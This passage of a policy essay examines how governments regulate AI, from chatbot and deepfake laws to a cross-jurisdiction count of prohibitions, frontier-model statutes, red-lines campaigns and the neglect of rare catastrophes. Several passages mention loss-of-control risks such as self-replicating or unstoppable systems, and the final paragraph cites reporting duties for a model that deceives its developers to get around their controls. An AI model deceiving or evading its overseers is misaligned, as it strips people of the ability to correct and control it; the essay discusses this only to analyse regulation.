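Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, a few weeks before the Raines sued. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work, but nobody may offer therapy through AI without a licensed professional, and each violation can cost $10,000. Tennessee followed in 2026 with a narrower law that forbids AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The European Commission, by contrast, decided to monitor therapy chatbots.

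Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, two months after the Meta story. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 while bereaved parents watched, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office. The full Senate had not yet voted on it in May. Civil liberties groups consider its language too broad. The House passed its own package of online safety bills, but several senators called it "toothless", Law360 reported in August in *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Legislators also disagree about whether federal law should override the states' rules.

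In Britain, the Grok image scandal did more than any death to expose a gap in the Online Safety Act. The Act already covered chatbots that search the web or let users share content, but not those that only generate their own answers, so Ofcom's case against X left out Grok's separate app. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which also made it a crime to supply nudification tools, lets ministers close the gap by regulation. A consultation on how to use this power opened on 8 December and runs until 26 January 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and Ofcom could fine them as it can fine platforms.

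Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a further criminal offence of making available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. Neither the government's announcement nor *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, mentions this offence. Clyde & Co may have been referring to the offences that cover image generators.

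China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. They combine content bans with detailed duties, including security assessments for services with more than a million registered users.

### Why images drew bans and chatbots drew duties

The most common explanation for why legislators have banned so little is that chatbots have many lawful uses. After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the trade group TechNet said the bill had threatened students' access to learning tools and crisis support, Tech Policy Press reported. OpenAI's economists and their academic co-authors found in 2025 that only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, so banning chatbots because of those conversations would also block many unrelated uses. But Grok's image editor had many lawful uses too, and the EU responded by requiring "reasonable and adequate"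 safeguards against a particular output. A legislature could write the same kind of rule against encouragement of self-harm. Lawful uses therefore explain why nobody has banned chatbots as such, but not why legislators have banned so few of the things chatbots do.

Causation is also harder to establish when a chatbot is blamed for a suicide. A fake nude wrongs the person it shows whatever happens next, but a suicide usually has several causes, as OpenAI argued in the Raine case. This makes a ban defined by its outcome nearly impossible to enforce, and it matters in court, where a family has to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death. Legislators can act without that proof. Congress passed Superfund before the EPA had finished its survey of Love Canal, and New York's list applies whether or not a child is harmed.

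Free speech carries more weight in the United States. American courts give almost no protection to child sexual abuse material, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites. A ban on sexual chat with minors is therefore fairly secure legally, unlike a ban on a chatbot's "personal opinions". Courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at an early stage of Garcia's case, which the parties later settled. Notices and crisis protocols avoid much of this problem, which probably makes them attractive to cautious legislators. But Britain has no First Amendment and also chose duties, so free speech law explains only part of the pattern.

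The main explanation is the lack of a suitable offence. Drafters of deepfake bans could borrow definitions from laws on intimate images and child abuse, but drafters of chatbot rules mostly had none to borrow. In Britain it is a crime to encourage suicide, but the offence assumes a person who intends to do so, and a chatbot is not a person and its maker rarely has that intent. The law firm Stephenson Harwood calls material that encourages suicide dangerous but not illegal, while the government lists it as illegal content. Both descriptions are understandable, because the law forbids the act, but it is difficult to identify a person who committed it when the material comes from a chatbot.

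Where an older rule existed, legislators usually chose a ban. Illinois and Tennessee could build on professional licensing, which already forbids unqualified people to practise as therapists. Sexual content for minors also had established definitions. New York's law takes its definition of sexually explicit conduct from a federal statute but leaves "flattery" and "sycophancy" undefined, the kind of terms that worry Gluck. The main distinction is therefore less between images and chatbots than between outputs that the law could already describe and outputs that are harmful only in context.

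Industry influence reinforced the pattern. Makers of nudification apps have little support in legislatures, whereas some of the world's richest companies make chatbots. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) found companies trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes similar bills in several states that protect children only if the company has "actual knowledge" or near certainty of a user's age. Safety advocates call this a loophole because a company could suspect that a user is a child and do nothing.

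Some opponents of bans have stronger arguments than self-interest. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warns that blanket bans and age checks repeat measures that failed on social media. It recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Its argument depends on how common the harms are.

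### How often chatbots cause harm

Nobody has measured how often chatbots cause suicide, self-harm or psychosis. The largest figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares represent over a million and more than half a million people a week, respectively.

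These figures count people in distress, most of whom may have been distressed before they used a chatbot. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, roughly 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Whether chatbots raise or lower the rate therefore can't be determined from a few dozen lawsuits, though even a very small effect in either direction would involve many lives.

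Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 patients, fewer than one in a thousand, whose chatbot use had possibly harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions. The true number is probably higher because psychiatrists rarely ask about chatbots, but the notes can't establish that chatbots caused the harm.

Experiments can establish causes, but only for milder effects. Goutbeek describes a randomised trial with 3,532 participants in which relationship-oriented AI increased emotional attachment. Participants assigned to more frequent use reported no measurable gain in well-being, yet wanted to use AI more. In a four-week trial of 981 people by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, those who chose to use ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, though lonelier people may have chosen to use it more.

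Other trials found benefits. In one with 210 adults, a purpose-built therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders more than being on a waiting list did. But researchers had designed and supervised that chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about how general assistants affect teenagers who confide in them.

Tests of safeguards show what can go wrong, but not how often. The Center for Countering Digital Hate set up ChatGPT accounts posing as 13-year-olds. It obtained harmful advice about self-harm within two minutes and much worse material after 65 minutes, as the safeguards weakened over the conversation. The testers were trying to get bad answers, which few children would do. In OpenAI's own evaluation, its clinicians judged that a GPT-5 model gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm,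 which suggests that design makes a large difference.

The evidence suggests that severe harm is rare among chatbot users but could still affect thousands of people. The crisis protocols in existing rules target the right people, but a company's protocol can still fail in a long conversation. California's audits address that problem better than a requirement to publish a policy.

Reminders fit the evidence worst. The average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day chatting, so a notice every three hours would never reach them. The testers' worst result came almost two hours before the first reminder would have been due. Hourly notices, which Connecticut and Washington require for minors, would at least appear during a long session, but someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot usually knows it is an AI.

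Many rules also leave out people who the evidence suggests are at risk. Several of the lawsuits concern adults, but most of the strongest protections apply only to minors. Most state laws exempt virtual assistants and productivity tools, although Goutbeek notes that many people who come to rely on AI emotionally began by using it for ordinary tasks. New York's second law covers those assistants, but only for children.

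Better evidence could improve the rules, but EU law makes it harder to collect. Goutbeek warns that EU rules would treat companion chatbots as medical devices if they were studied in a clinical setting, which blocks the research that regulators need. Goutbeek proposes that independent testers rate companion chatbots for safety, much as Europe's crash-test programme rates cars.

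## What the lists cover and what they leave out

Most of the deepfake and chatbot rules described so far address harms that had already made the news. To find out whether governments also forbid the kinds of AI that could cause a catastrophe, we have to count prohibitions across whole legal systems. The best available count, by Schwab and colleagues, covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, ranging from Britain, Japan and Brazil to Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. None of these is home to a company that builds the most powerful AI models, so each has to regulate models built elsewhere.

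### How the researchers counted

Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They accepted only original texts, not summaries or news reports. A document counted if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or if it contained rules for the particular risks of such models. Two risks qualified automatically: loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A law written in general terms counted only if it named a harm such as voice cloning and explicitly covered AI-generated material. The 101 documents that met these criteria ranged from statutes to national strategies.

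The researchers then copied out every provision on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions or incident reporting, and recorded who had to obey it, how binding it was and what it forbade. The AI model Claude Opus proposed most of the passages and labels, and a researcher checked each one against the original. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. A blank in the data is a "confirmed absence", meaning that a full search found nothing. Only Nigeria and South Africa had no provisions on prohibitions or on monitoring for breaches.

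### What the 127 prohibitions forbid

The search found 127 prohibitions. Ninety forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with about a fifth (roughly five) of the capability prohibitions. The United Arab Emirates has ten of the capability prohibitions, Australia six and India three.

Schwab and colleagues use "prohibition" loosely. Only 39 of the 127 prohibitions they list are absolute bans. The others include conditional bans and restrictions, and some from Australia, India, the UAE and Israel only recommend what organisations "should" do. Many from Japan and Taiwan require a precaution, and a company that takes it has complied even if the harm the precaution was meant to prevent still happens.

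The researchers sorted the prohibitions by subject using two lists of areas that may need red lines. One came from the Athens Roundtable, a series of meetings on AI and the rule of law whose seventh edition brought 76 experts from 16 countries to London. The other came from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign.

| Area | Athens Roundtable | Global Call | Prohibitions found |
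|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and children's safety | Yes | Yes, as two areas | Many |
| Human rights and justice | Yes | No | 15 |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Some, nearly three-quarters of them Emirati |
| CBRN weapons | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Offensive cyber capability | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| AI control of critical infrastructure | Yes | Part of offensive cyber | 0 |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes, with military escalation | Yes | Outside the count |

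The Athens areas cover 54 per cent of the prohibitions and the Global Call's areas cover 43 per cent. The difference comes mainly from the EU's Article 5, whose bans on practices such as face scraping and biometric categorisation fall under human rights. In the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions sorted this way concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice.

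The Emirati provisions on loss of control are the main exception, but they have little legal force. Emirati ethics documents rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. The country's December 2022 AI ethics principles are non-binding. The only binding provisions the researchers found in the Emirates are two conditional prohibitions in the data protection rules of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a financial free zone.

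Other governments' rules on loss of control are hard to combine. In Australia, New South Wales has an assessment framework for its own agencies that covers real-time kill switches and limits on self-replication. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit not to proceed with a model under certain conditions. Each of these rules has a different threshold or trigger.

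### Who would notice a breach

Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 per cent include no way to detect a breach. Of the rest, more than half rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself, and another 30 per cent do not specify a monitor. That leaves about eight with a named outside monitor, such as the police in Taiwan or a returning officer in Singapore. Eleven jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or a similar testing body, but none has assigned that body to watch for breaches of a prohibition.

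The strictest rules are the least likely to include a way to detect violations. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 have none, mostly because they belong to criminal statutes and ethics charters that depend on complaints and ordinary policing. This works tolerably well for deepfakes, since a victim who discovers a fake nude can report it. But if a model helps someone make a virus, there may be no victim to complain until the virus has been used.

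A regulator could test a model for a dangerous capability before release, but it would need to know what level is too high, and no prohibition in the sample sets one. The most relevant test for weapons uplift compares what people can do with the model and without it. Schwab and colleagues found that test in only two documents: the EU's code of practice and a description of how the UK's AI Security Institute evaluates models.

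### Reasons for caution about the count

The count leaves out the United States and China, where the companies that build the most powerful models are based. It also leaves out military and national security rules, because governments often exempt these fields from their AI laws and do not publish the rules that apply instead. Some governments may therefore have unpublished rules on AI cyberweapons.

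Conduct can be illegal even if no AI prohibition covers it. Someone who uses a chatbot to build a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers is committing a crime in most countries, whatever tools they use. The count includes such laws only if they mention AI. The gap therefore concerns the companies that build and release systems with these capabilities much more than the people who would misuse them.

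Governments also address catastrophic risk through duties. Of the provisions on risk assessment, 21 mention cyber risks and 11 mention CBRN uplift, which only one prohibition mentions. But these duties are often weak. Only 85 of the study's 382 provisions are binding, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

The paper is a working draft, and some of its figures need another look. For example, it puts loss of control at "more than half" of the prohibitions in the most severe areas, but the share should be nearly all, since only one prohibition covers CBRN weapons and none cover cyberattacks or infrastructure. One of the five researchers works for The Future Society, which helps run the Global Call, so at least one has an interest in the result. The jurisdictions are not a random sample, and the paper counts provisions without measuring how strong they are.

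The main finding is probably still right. Any provision on CBRN uplift or loss of control qualified automatically, so these were more likely to be found than most other rules. Twelve documents define only generative AI, which might have tilted the count towards images and text, but a repeat of the main analysis without them showed a sharper pattern.

### Deepfakes, chatbots and frontier models in US state law

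A separate count for the United States shows a similar imbalance. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, lists 136 AI laws that states had enacted that year by 21 November. Deepfakes account for 65 of them. Five concern chatbots, and four more stop AI from posing as a nurse or doing a therapist's job. Only one, California's SB 53, deals with catastrophic risks from the most capable ("frontier") models. New York's governor signed a second, the RAISE Act, after MultiState's cut-off.

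The totals depend on what counts as an AI law. MultiState includes rules on self-driving cars and AI study committees. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) counts only laws that affect private developers and deployers, and finds 27 across 14 states in three years. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 AI laws in 2025 alone.

The centre's director, Babwah Brennen (2026), reported another 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026 in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. Fourteen of them dealt with companion chatbots or similar products. No state had yet added a full frontier law that year, though Illinois legislators had passed a bill and Connecticut had adopted only protections for whistleblowers at frontier companies. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, already counted Illinois as the third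 state with a frontier law.

The deepfake and frontier laws also differ in kind. Of the 136 laws on MultiState's list, 110 place no duties on private developers or deployers. Most of these criminalise or prohibit particular misuses of AI, or let victims sue, and restrictions on deepfakes are the most common type. The frontier laws in California and New York require developers to adopt a safety framework, assess critical risks and report critical safety incidents. The Illinois bill adds outside audits from 2028. None of the three lists capabilities a model must not have.

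A simple tally exaggerates the imbalance, however. A state's deepfake law mostly protects people in that state, so covering the country would take fifty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so one Californian law on frontier models can affect much of the industry. According to Engine, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set the standard for everyone. Two or three frontier laws may therefore have a wide effect, though they impose duties rather than prohibitions.

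### What campaigners want governments to forbid

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. They ask governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with independent checks that companies and countries comply. The campaign gives ten examples of red lines but does not endorse a specific list, because it wants scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions.

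Six of the examples concern uses of AI:

- letting AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- systems that pose as humans without disclosing that they are AI
- generating child sexual abuse material, or manipulating children
- superhuman persuasion of large populations

The other four concern what the campaign calls AI behaviours, which are mostly close to capabilities. They are the uncontrolled release of systems that can attack critical infrastructure, systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without permission, and systems that people can't immediately shut down after losing control of them.

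The campaign's examples that existing law already covers are almost all uses. The EU forbids AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and some social scoring, and most American chatbot laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Schwab and colleagues found only scattered, mostly non-binding provisions on the four behaviours. They wanted to learn whether national laws could supply material for an international agreement, and concluded that the laws largely could not.

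The campaign argues that an agreement is still feasible because even rival governments want to avoid a disaster that would cross their borders. It cites the nuclear and biological weapons treaties that governments negotiated during the Cold War. The argument is strongest for banning a use that no government relies on. The United States and China have already agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Limits on self-improving AI would be harder to agree on, because a government may fear that a rival would ignore them and gain an advantage.

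Progress at the UN has been slow. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and on ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wanted safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026), but even that timetable would miss the campaign's deadline by most of a year.

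### What AI companies forbid

The usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all forbid customers from using their models for help with weapons, including CBRN weapons, or cyberattacks. Schwab and colleagues found only one prohibition across CBRN weapons and offensive cyber capability. A company can act faster than the police because it can refuse a request or close an account without proving a crime.

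Several companies have also published safety frameworks, which cover what a model can do rather than how customers use it. The Global Call cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. For example, if a model reached a critical level of cyberattack capability, OpenAI's framework would require the company to halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. This comes closer to prohibiting a capability than almost anything in national law.

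But a company writes and enforces these rules itself, and can change them. The Grok scandal showed that a rule for users achieves little when the product carries out requests that break it. Hugging Face's rules against non-consensual sexual imagery did not lead most developers on its site to moderate their tools. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account for the company to suspend.

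Commercial pressure is another weakness. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War restricted the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that need no human control. In early 2026, the company refused to drop those limits, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits. Anthropic's limits depended on its willingness to resist a very large customer.

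### Why the count cannot explain the gap

These comparisons show that governments rarely forbid the most dangerous AI capabilities. Schwab and colleagues recorded what each provision requires but not what prompted it, so the comparisons don't show whether the absence of a catastrophe is the reason.

Some of the data suggest that scandals alone don't explain the bans. Much of the concentration of bans in human rights comes from the EU's original Article 5, and face scraping is the only one of its eight bans with a clear link to a scandal. The Emirati ethics principles on AI date from the month after ChatGPT's release. AI companies also banned help with weapons without waiting for an attack.

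Bans tend to cluster where they fit into existing law, which could produce the same pattern even if no incident had ever made the news.

In the United States, incidents clearly matter to legislators. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in the year and linked them partly to several high-profile incidents. Legislators also had another reason to choose the subject. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws his administration considered too burdensome, but said federal law should leave child safety to the states. Babwah Brennen thinks the order may have steered states towards such laws, although the subject would probably have attracted attention anyway. The order can't explain why deepfakes dominated the 2025 count, because nearly all of those laws came before it.

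A better test would be to date every prohibition and check whether a relevant incident came shortly before it. Schwab and colleagues have published the dates of all 101 documents in their study, and other researchers can request the individual provisions, so most of the material already exists.

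## Why rules made after incidents miss rare catastrophes

Governments that write AI rules in response to incidents will usually overlook rare, enormous disasters, even if these do more harm on average than common incidents. This follows from simple arithmetic and doesn't require officials to be careless or biased.

In a hypothetical example, harm A happens 1,000 times a year and does 1 unit of damage each time. Harm B has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any given year and would do 1,000,000 units of damage. B does 10,000 units of damage a year on average, ten times as much as A. But the chance that B doesn't happen in a given decade is about 90 per cent (0.99 to the tenth power), so a rule-maker who goes by incidents will probably see 10,000 cases of A in that time and none of B. It takes 69 years before B is more likely than not to have happened at least once.

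Suppose the rule-maker can pass only one law, either to halve the number of cases of A or to halve the chance of B. The law on A would save 500 a year, and the law on B would save an average of 5,000 a year. In nine decades out of ten, a rule-maker guided by past incidents would choose the law on A.

In the remaining decade, B happens, and the rule-maker is likely to overestimate its cost instead. One B in ten years looks like an average cost of 100,000 a year, ten times the true figure. Incidents would give the right average over many centuries, but in any one decade they make B look either harmless or far more common than it is.

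### Uncertain probabilities

In reality nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the comparison depends heavily on the estimate:

| B's yearly probability | B's average cost per year | Compared with A | Chance of ten years without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 10,000 | Ten times as high | 90.4 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | The same | 99.0 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 100 | A tenth | 99.9 per cent |

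A sceptic who puts the probability below 0.1 per cent can reasonably conclude that A deserves more attention. But the record of incidents can't show which estimate is right, because ten years without B are very likely under all of them.

Someone who finds the highest and lowest estimates equally plausible should expect B to cost about 5,050 a year, the average of the two and still about five times A's cost. Ten years without B would make the lower estimate slightly more plausible, but would reduce the expected cost only to about 4,800. Even someone who gives the 1 per cent estimate a one-in-ten chance of being right, and thinks B is otherwise impossible, should take B as seriously as A.

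The harm B could cause is uncertain too. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012) point out in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* that catastrophes tend to follow fat-tailed distributions, in which a few cases can be far larger than the rest. The worst event on record may therefore be a poor guide to the worst event possible.

### Counting near misses

Near misses can reveal a rare danger much sooner. Suppose a dangerous event happens once a year on average, and one in a hundred of these events ends in B. B's probability is still about 1 per cent a year, but the rule-maker can expect about ten near misses in a decade, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 20,000. If dangerous events happen only once in ten years on average and one in ten ends in B, the chance of a decade without any dangerous event is about 35 per cent, still far lower than the 90 per cent chance of a decade without B.

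Somebody has to estimate how often a near miss would turn into a catastrophe, though, and a tenfold error could make B look no worse than A. People also have to act on what they find. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, use this record to show how a run of successes can create a false sense of security. But NASA knew about near misses on earlier flights, when hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets, and kept flying.

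### Why people ignore rare disasters until they happen

Psychologists have found a similar pattern in individual choices. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students to choose between options for real money. In one problem, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Half of the students read a description of the options. The others had to learn about them by clicking a button to see sample results, as many times as they liked, before choosing.

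Of the students who read the description, 64 per cent took the small certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who learned by clicking. The second group typically clicked about 15 times across both options, so many saw the large loss less often than its probability implied, or never saw it.

Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error does not fully explain why people who learn from experience underweight rare events. Sampling error alone would be a problem for legislators, because a few years of AI incidents are also a small sample. The experiment counted any outcome with a probability of up to 20 per cent as rare. People could easily overlook something with a probability of 1 per cent a year.

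People who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy flood insurance if there has not been a flood recently. Many people buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, but the number of policies falls as memories fade. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) explains that people tend to sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe". In one experiment, people would pay little or nothing to insure against a risk below a certain probability, but far more than the expected loss once the probability was above it. Sunstein calls risks below the threshold "off-screen".

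One person can sensibly ignore a 1 in 500,000 risk, but a government has to think about everyone. If 200 million people face that risk, about 400 of them will be harmed.

When a risk frightens people, they may hardly notice how likely it is, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. In an experiment he cites, people said how much they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty or a possible painful electric shock. The median offer to avoid the penalty was $1 when its probability was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent. For the shock, the median offers at the same probabilities were $7 and $10.

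Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he mentioned cancer without describing it, they offered an average of $71 for a risk of one in a million and $194 for a risk ten times as high. When he described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, they offered $133 and $241. The students were less sensitive to probability after the vivid description, as he predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant.

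Outrage also affects how people judge risk. In studies that Sunstein summarises, people felt much more threatened by radiation from nuclear waste than by radon, a natural radioactive gas, even when the risk was identical. The source of the radiation affected how threatened they felt about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. If people react to AI in the same way, they will demand action on a harm they can blame on someone, such as Grok's images, sooner than on a larger harm that nobody has caused yet.

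Probability neglect can also make people worry too much. A vivid story about machines taking over the world might frighten them however unlikely it is, and critics often accuse AI safety campaigns of exploiting this. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests reminding people of cases in which things went badly wrong, while warning against overreaction. Campaigners against AI catastrophe have no such case to point to, so they must rely on scenarios and comparisons with other technologies.

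### The tragedy of the uncommons

In a "tragedy of the commons", people ruin a shared resource because each of them gains by overusing it. Societies can learn from experience to manage such resources. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) that societies can't learn this way about a catastrophe that happens once or never.

Wiener gives several reasons why governments neglect these risks. People can't easily imagine an event that has no precedent, and they may feel numb when they think about very large numbers of deaths. The threat of punishment or a lawsuit also deters people less when the possible damage is enormous. In the worked example, if the company responsible for B were worth only 100,000, it could pay for at most a tenth of the damage. Politicians also have little incentive to prevent B, because doing so would rarely bring them any credit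 before the next election.

The public usually worries more than experts do about dramatic dangers, as at Love Canal, where alarm spread through an availability cascade. But *Risk and Regulatory Policy* (Wiener, 2010), a set of slides for an OECD conference, suggests that experts worry more than the public about the rarest catastrophes, because the public has no event to react to. Its examples include a global pandemic, an asteroid collision and the collapse of the financial system, but not AI.

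Wiener also warns governments against becoming obsessed with rare catastrophes. The number of possible disasters grows as governments consider less likely ones, and preventing one may make another more likely. He recommends that a central office in each government examine these trade-offs and prompt ministries to act on catastrophic risks they would otherwise neglect.

### The Commission's first review of the EU's list

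The European Commission's yearly review of the EU's list of prohibited uses, under Article 112 of the AI Act, is already a little like Wiener's office. The first review, published in May 2026, shows how such a procedure can unintentionally leave out rare catastrophes.

The European Commission requires both a threat to EU values or rights and a gap in other EU law before it reopens the list. Neither condition requires that anyone has already been harmed. A system that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus might well meet both. But the Commission also wanted "substantial evidence", which it looked for mostly in past events and in what governments and the public told it.

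For past events, the Commission relied mainly on the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers most of its information from the media. The monitor listed 3,791 incidents between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU rules, and about 10 per cent involved products such as medical devices and self-driving cars. The Commission excluded hypothetical risks that had not caused any harm and limited its analysis to damage that had happened or was reasonably likely to. It then examined about 30 per cent of the incidents, some 1,100, more closely.

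A report of Harm A would have passed this test, while a warning about Harm B would probably have been classed as hypothetical. The words "reasonably likely" could cover some near misses, but few people would call a 1 per cent chance per year reasonably likely.

When the European Commission consulted the member states in May 2025, most of those at the meeting saw no need to change the list of prohibited uses, and nine confirmed this in writing. They pointed out that the bans had applied only since February and that enforcement had not begun, so there was little experience to draw on. That is a good reason not to judge how well the existing bans work, but a weaker reason not to ask whether one is missing. A public consultation that summer received 547 responses, just over a tenth of which proposed new bans.

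One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure, among other things. Such a ban would have been unusual, since none of the 127 prohibitions counted in twenty jurisdictions covered offensive cyber capability. The European Commission decided that existing laws, including a 2013 directive on attacks against computer systems, seemed to cover the risk, and it put the idea aside for further monitoring.

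A 2011 directive already required EU countries to punish people who produce sexual images of children, but the Commission's review still identified AI systems that generate such images, or nude deepfakes of real people, as a possible gap. The Commission most likely treated these systems differently from cybersecurity threats because the database contained many deepfake incidents. Cybersecurity law may also be more complete, but the review did not examine in any detail whether it would stop a company from releasing a dangerous system.

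The European Commission's review named only one gap in the list of prohibited uses, nudification tools, and lawmakers had provisionally agreed to close it 13 days before the Commission published its findings on 20 May. In the Commission's defence, the incidents it studied ended seven months before the Grok scandal, so there was evidence of a gap before the scandal. But the Commission promised only further analysis, which was no longer necessary by then.

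The review was also cautious about harms with known victims. One member state and several other respondents raised concerns about therapy chatbots. The European Commission answered that some of these chatbots count as medical devices and the most harmful may already break the ban on manipulation. Most of the others did not fit any high-risk use on the Commission's list, so it decided to monitor them and collect more evidence. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, criticises this decision because such chatbots have been linked to deaths in Europe.

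The Commission therefore overlooks more than catastrophic risks, but waiting has different consequences for the two kinds of risk. If therapy chatbots are harming people, more cases will probably appear before the next review, and the Commission can then reconsider. But it would learn almost nothing about B from a year without a catastrophe.

### What incident databases record and miss

The Commission acknowledged that incident databases are incomplete and that their short summaries often made events hard to classify. Researchers who use the databases report more specific problems.

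*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combines 9,705 entries, each represented by a single media article, from the three main public collections: the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. All three depend heavily on journalists, although the last two also accept reports from the public. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases miss unreported cases and overrepresent those involving large companies in English-speaking countries.

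Slow harms are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children and found no account by a child, only accounts that came through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that a newspaper can report. Rules based on incident databases are therefore likely to neglect gradual harms as well as catastrophes, and focus on harms that are sudden, visible and fairly common.

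Incident counts are hard to interpret even for the harms they include. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a count can rise because journalists pay more attention, more people use AI, or each use becomes more dangerous. In the AI Incident Database, they found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. But those twelve entries covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations, mostly because a few described large groups of users.

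Mengesha and colleagues treat such figures as a minimum and warn against taking missing data to mean no harm occurred. They recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The three probabilities for Harm B in the table already span a factor of 100, so this rule would probably rule out estimates for most AI catastrophes. Withholding an estimate is honest, but it leaves a government with no figure to compare with the thousands of incidents it can count.

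Reports of near misses could fill some of this gap. The AI Incident Database accepts them, but the AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves them out, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. California's law on frontier models partly covers them. Even when nobody has been hurt, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

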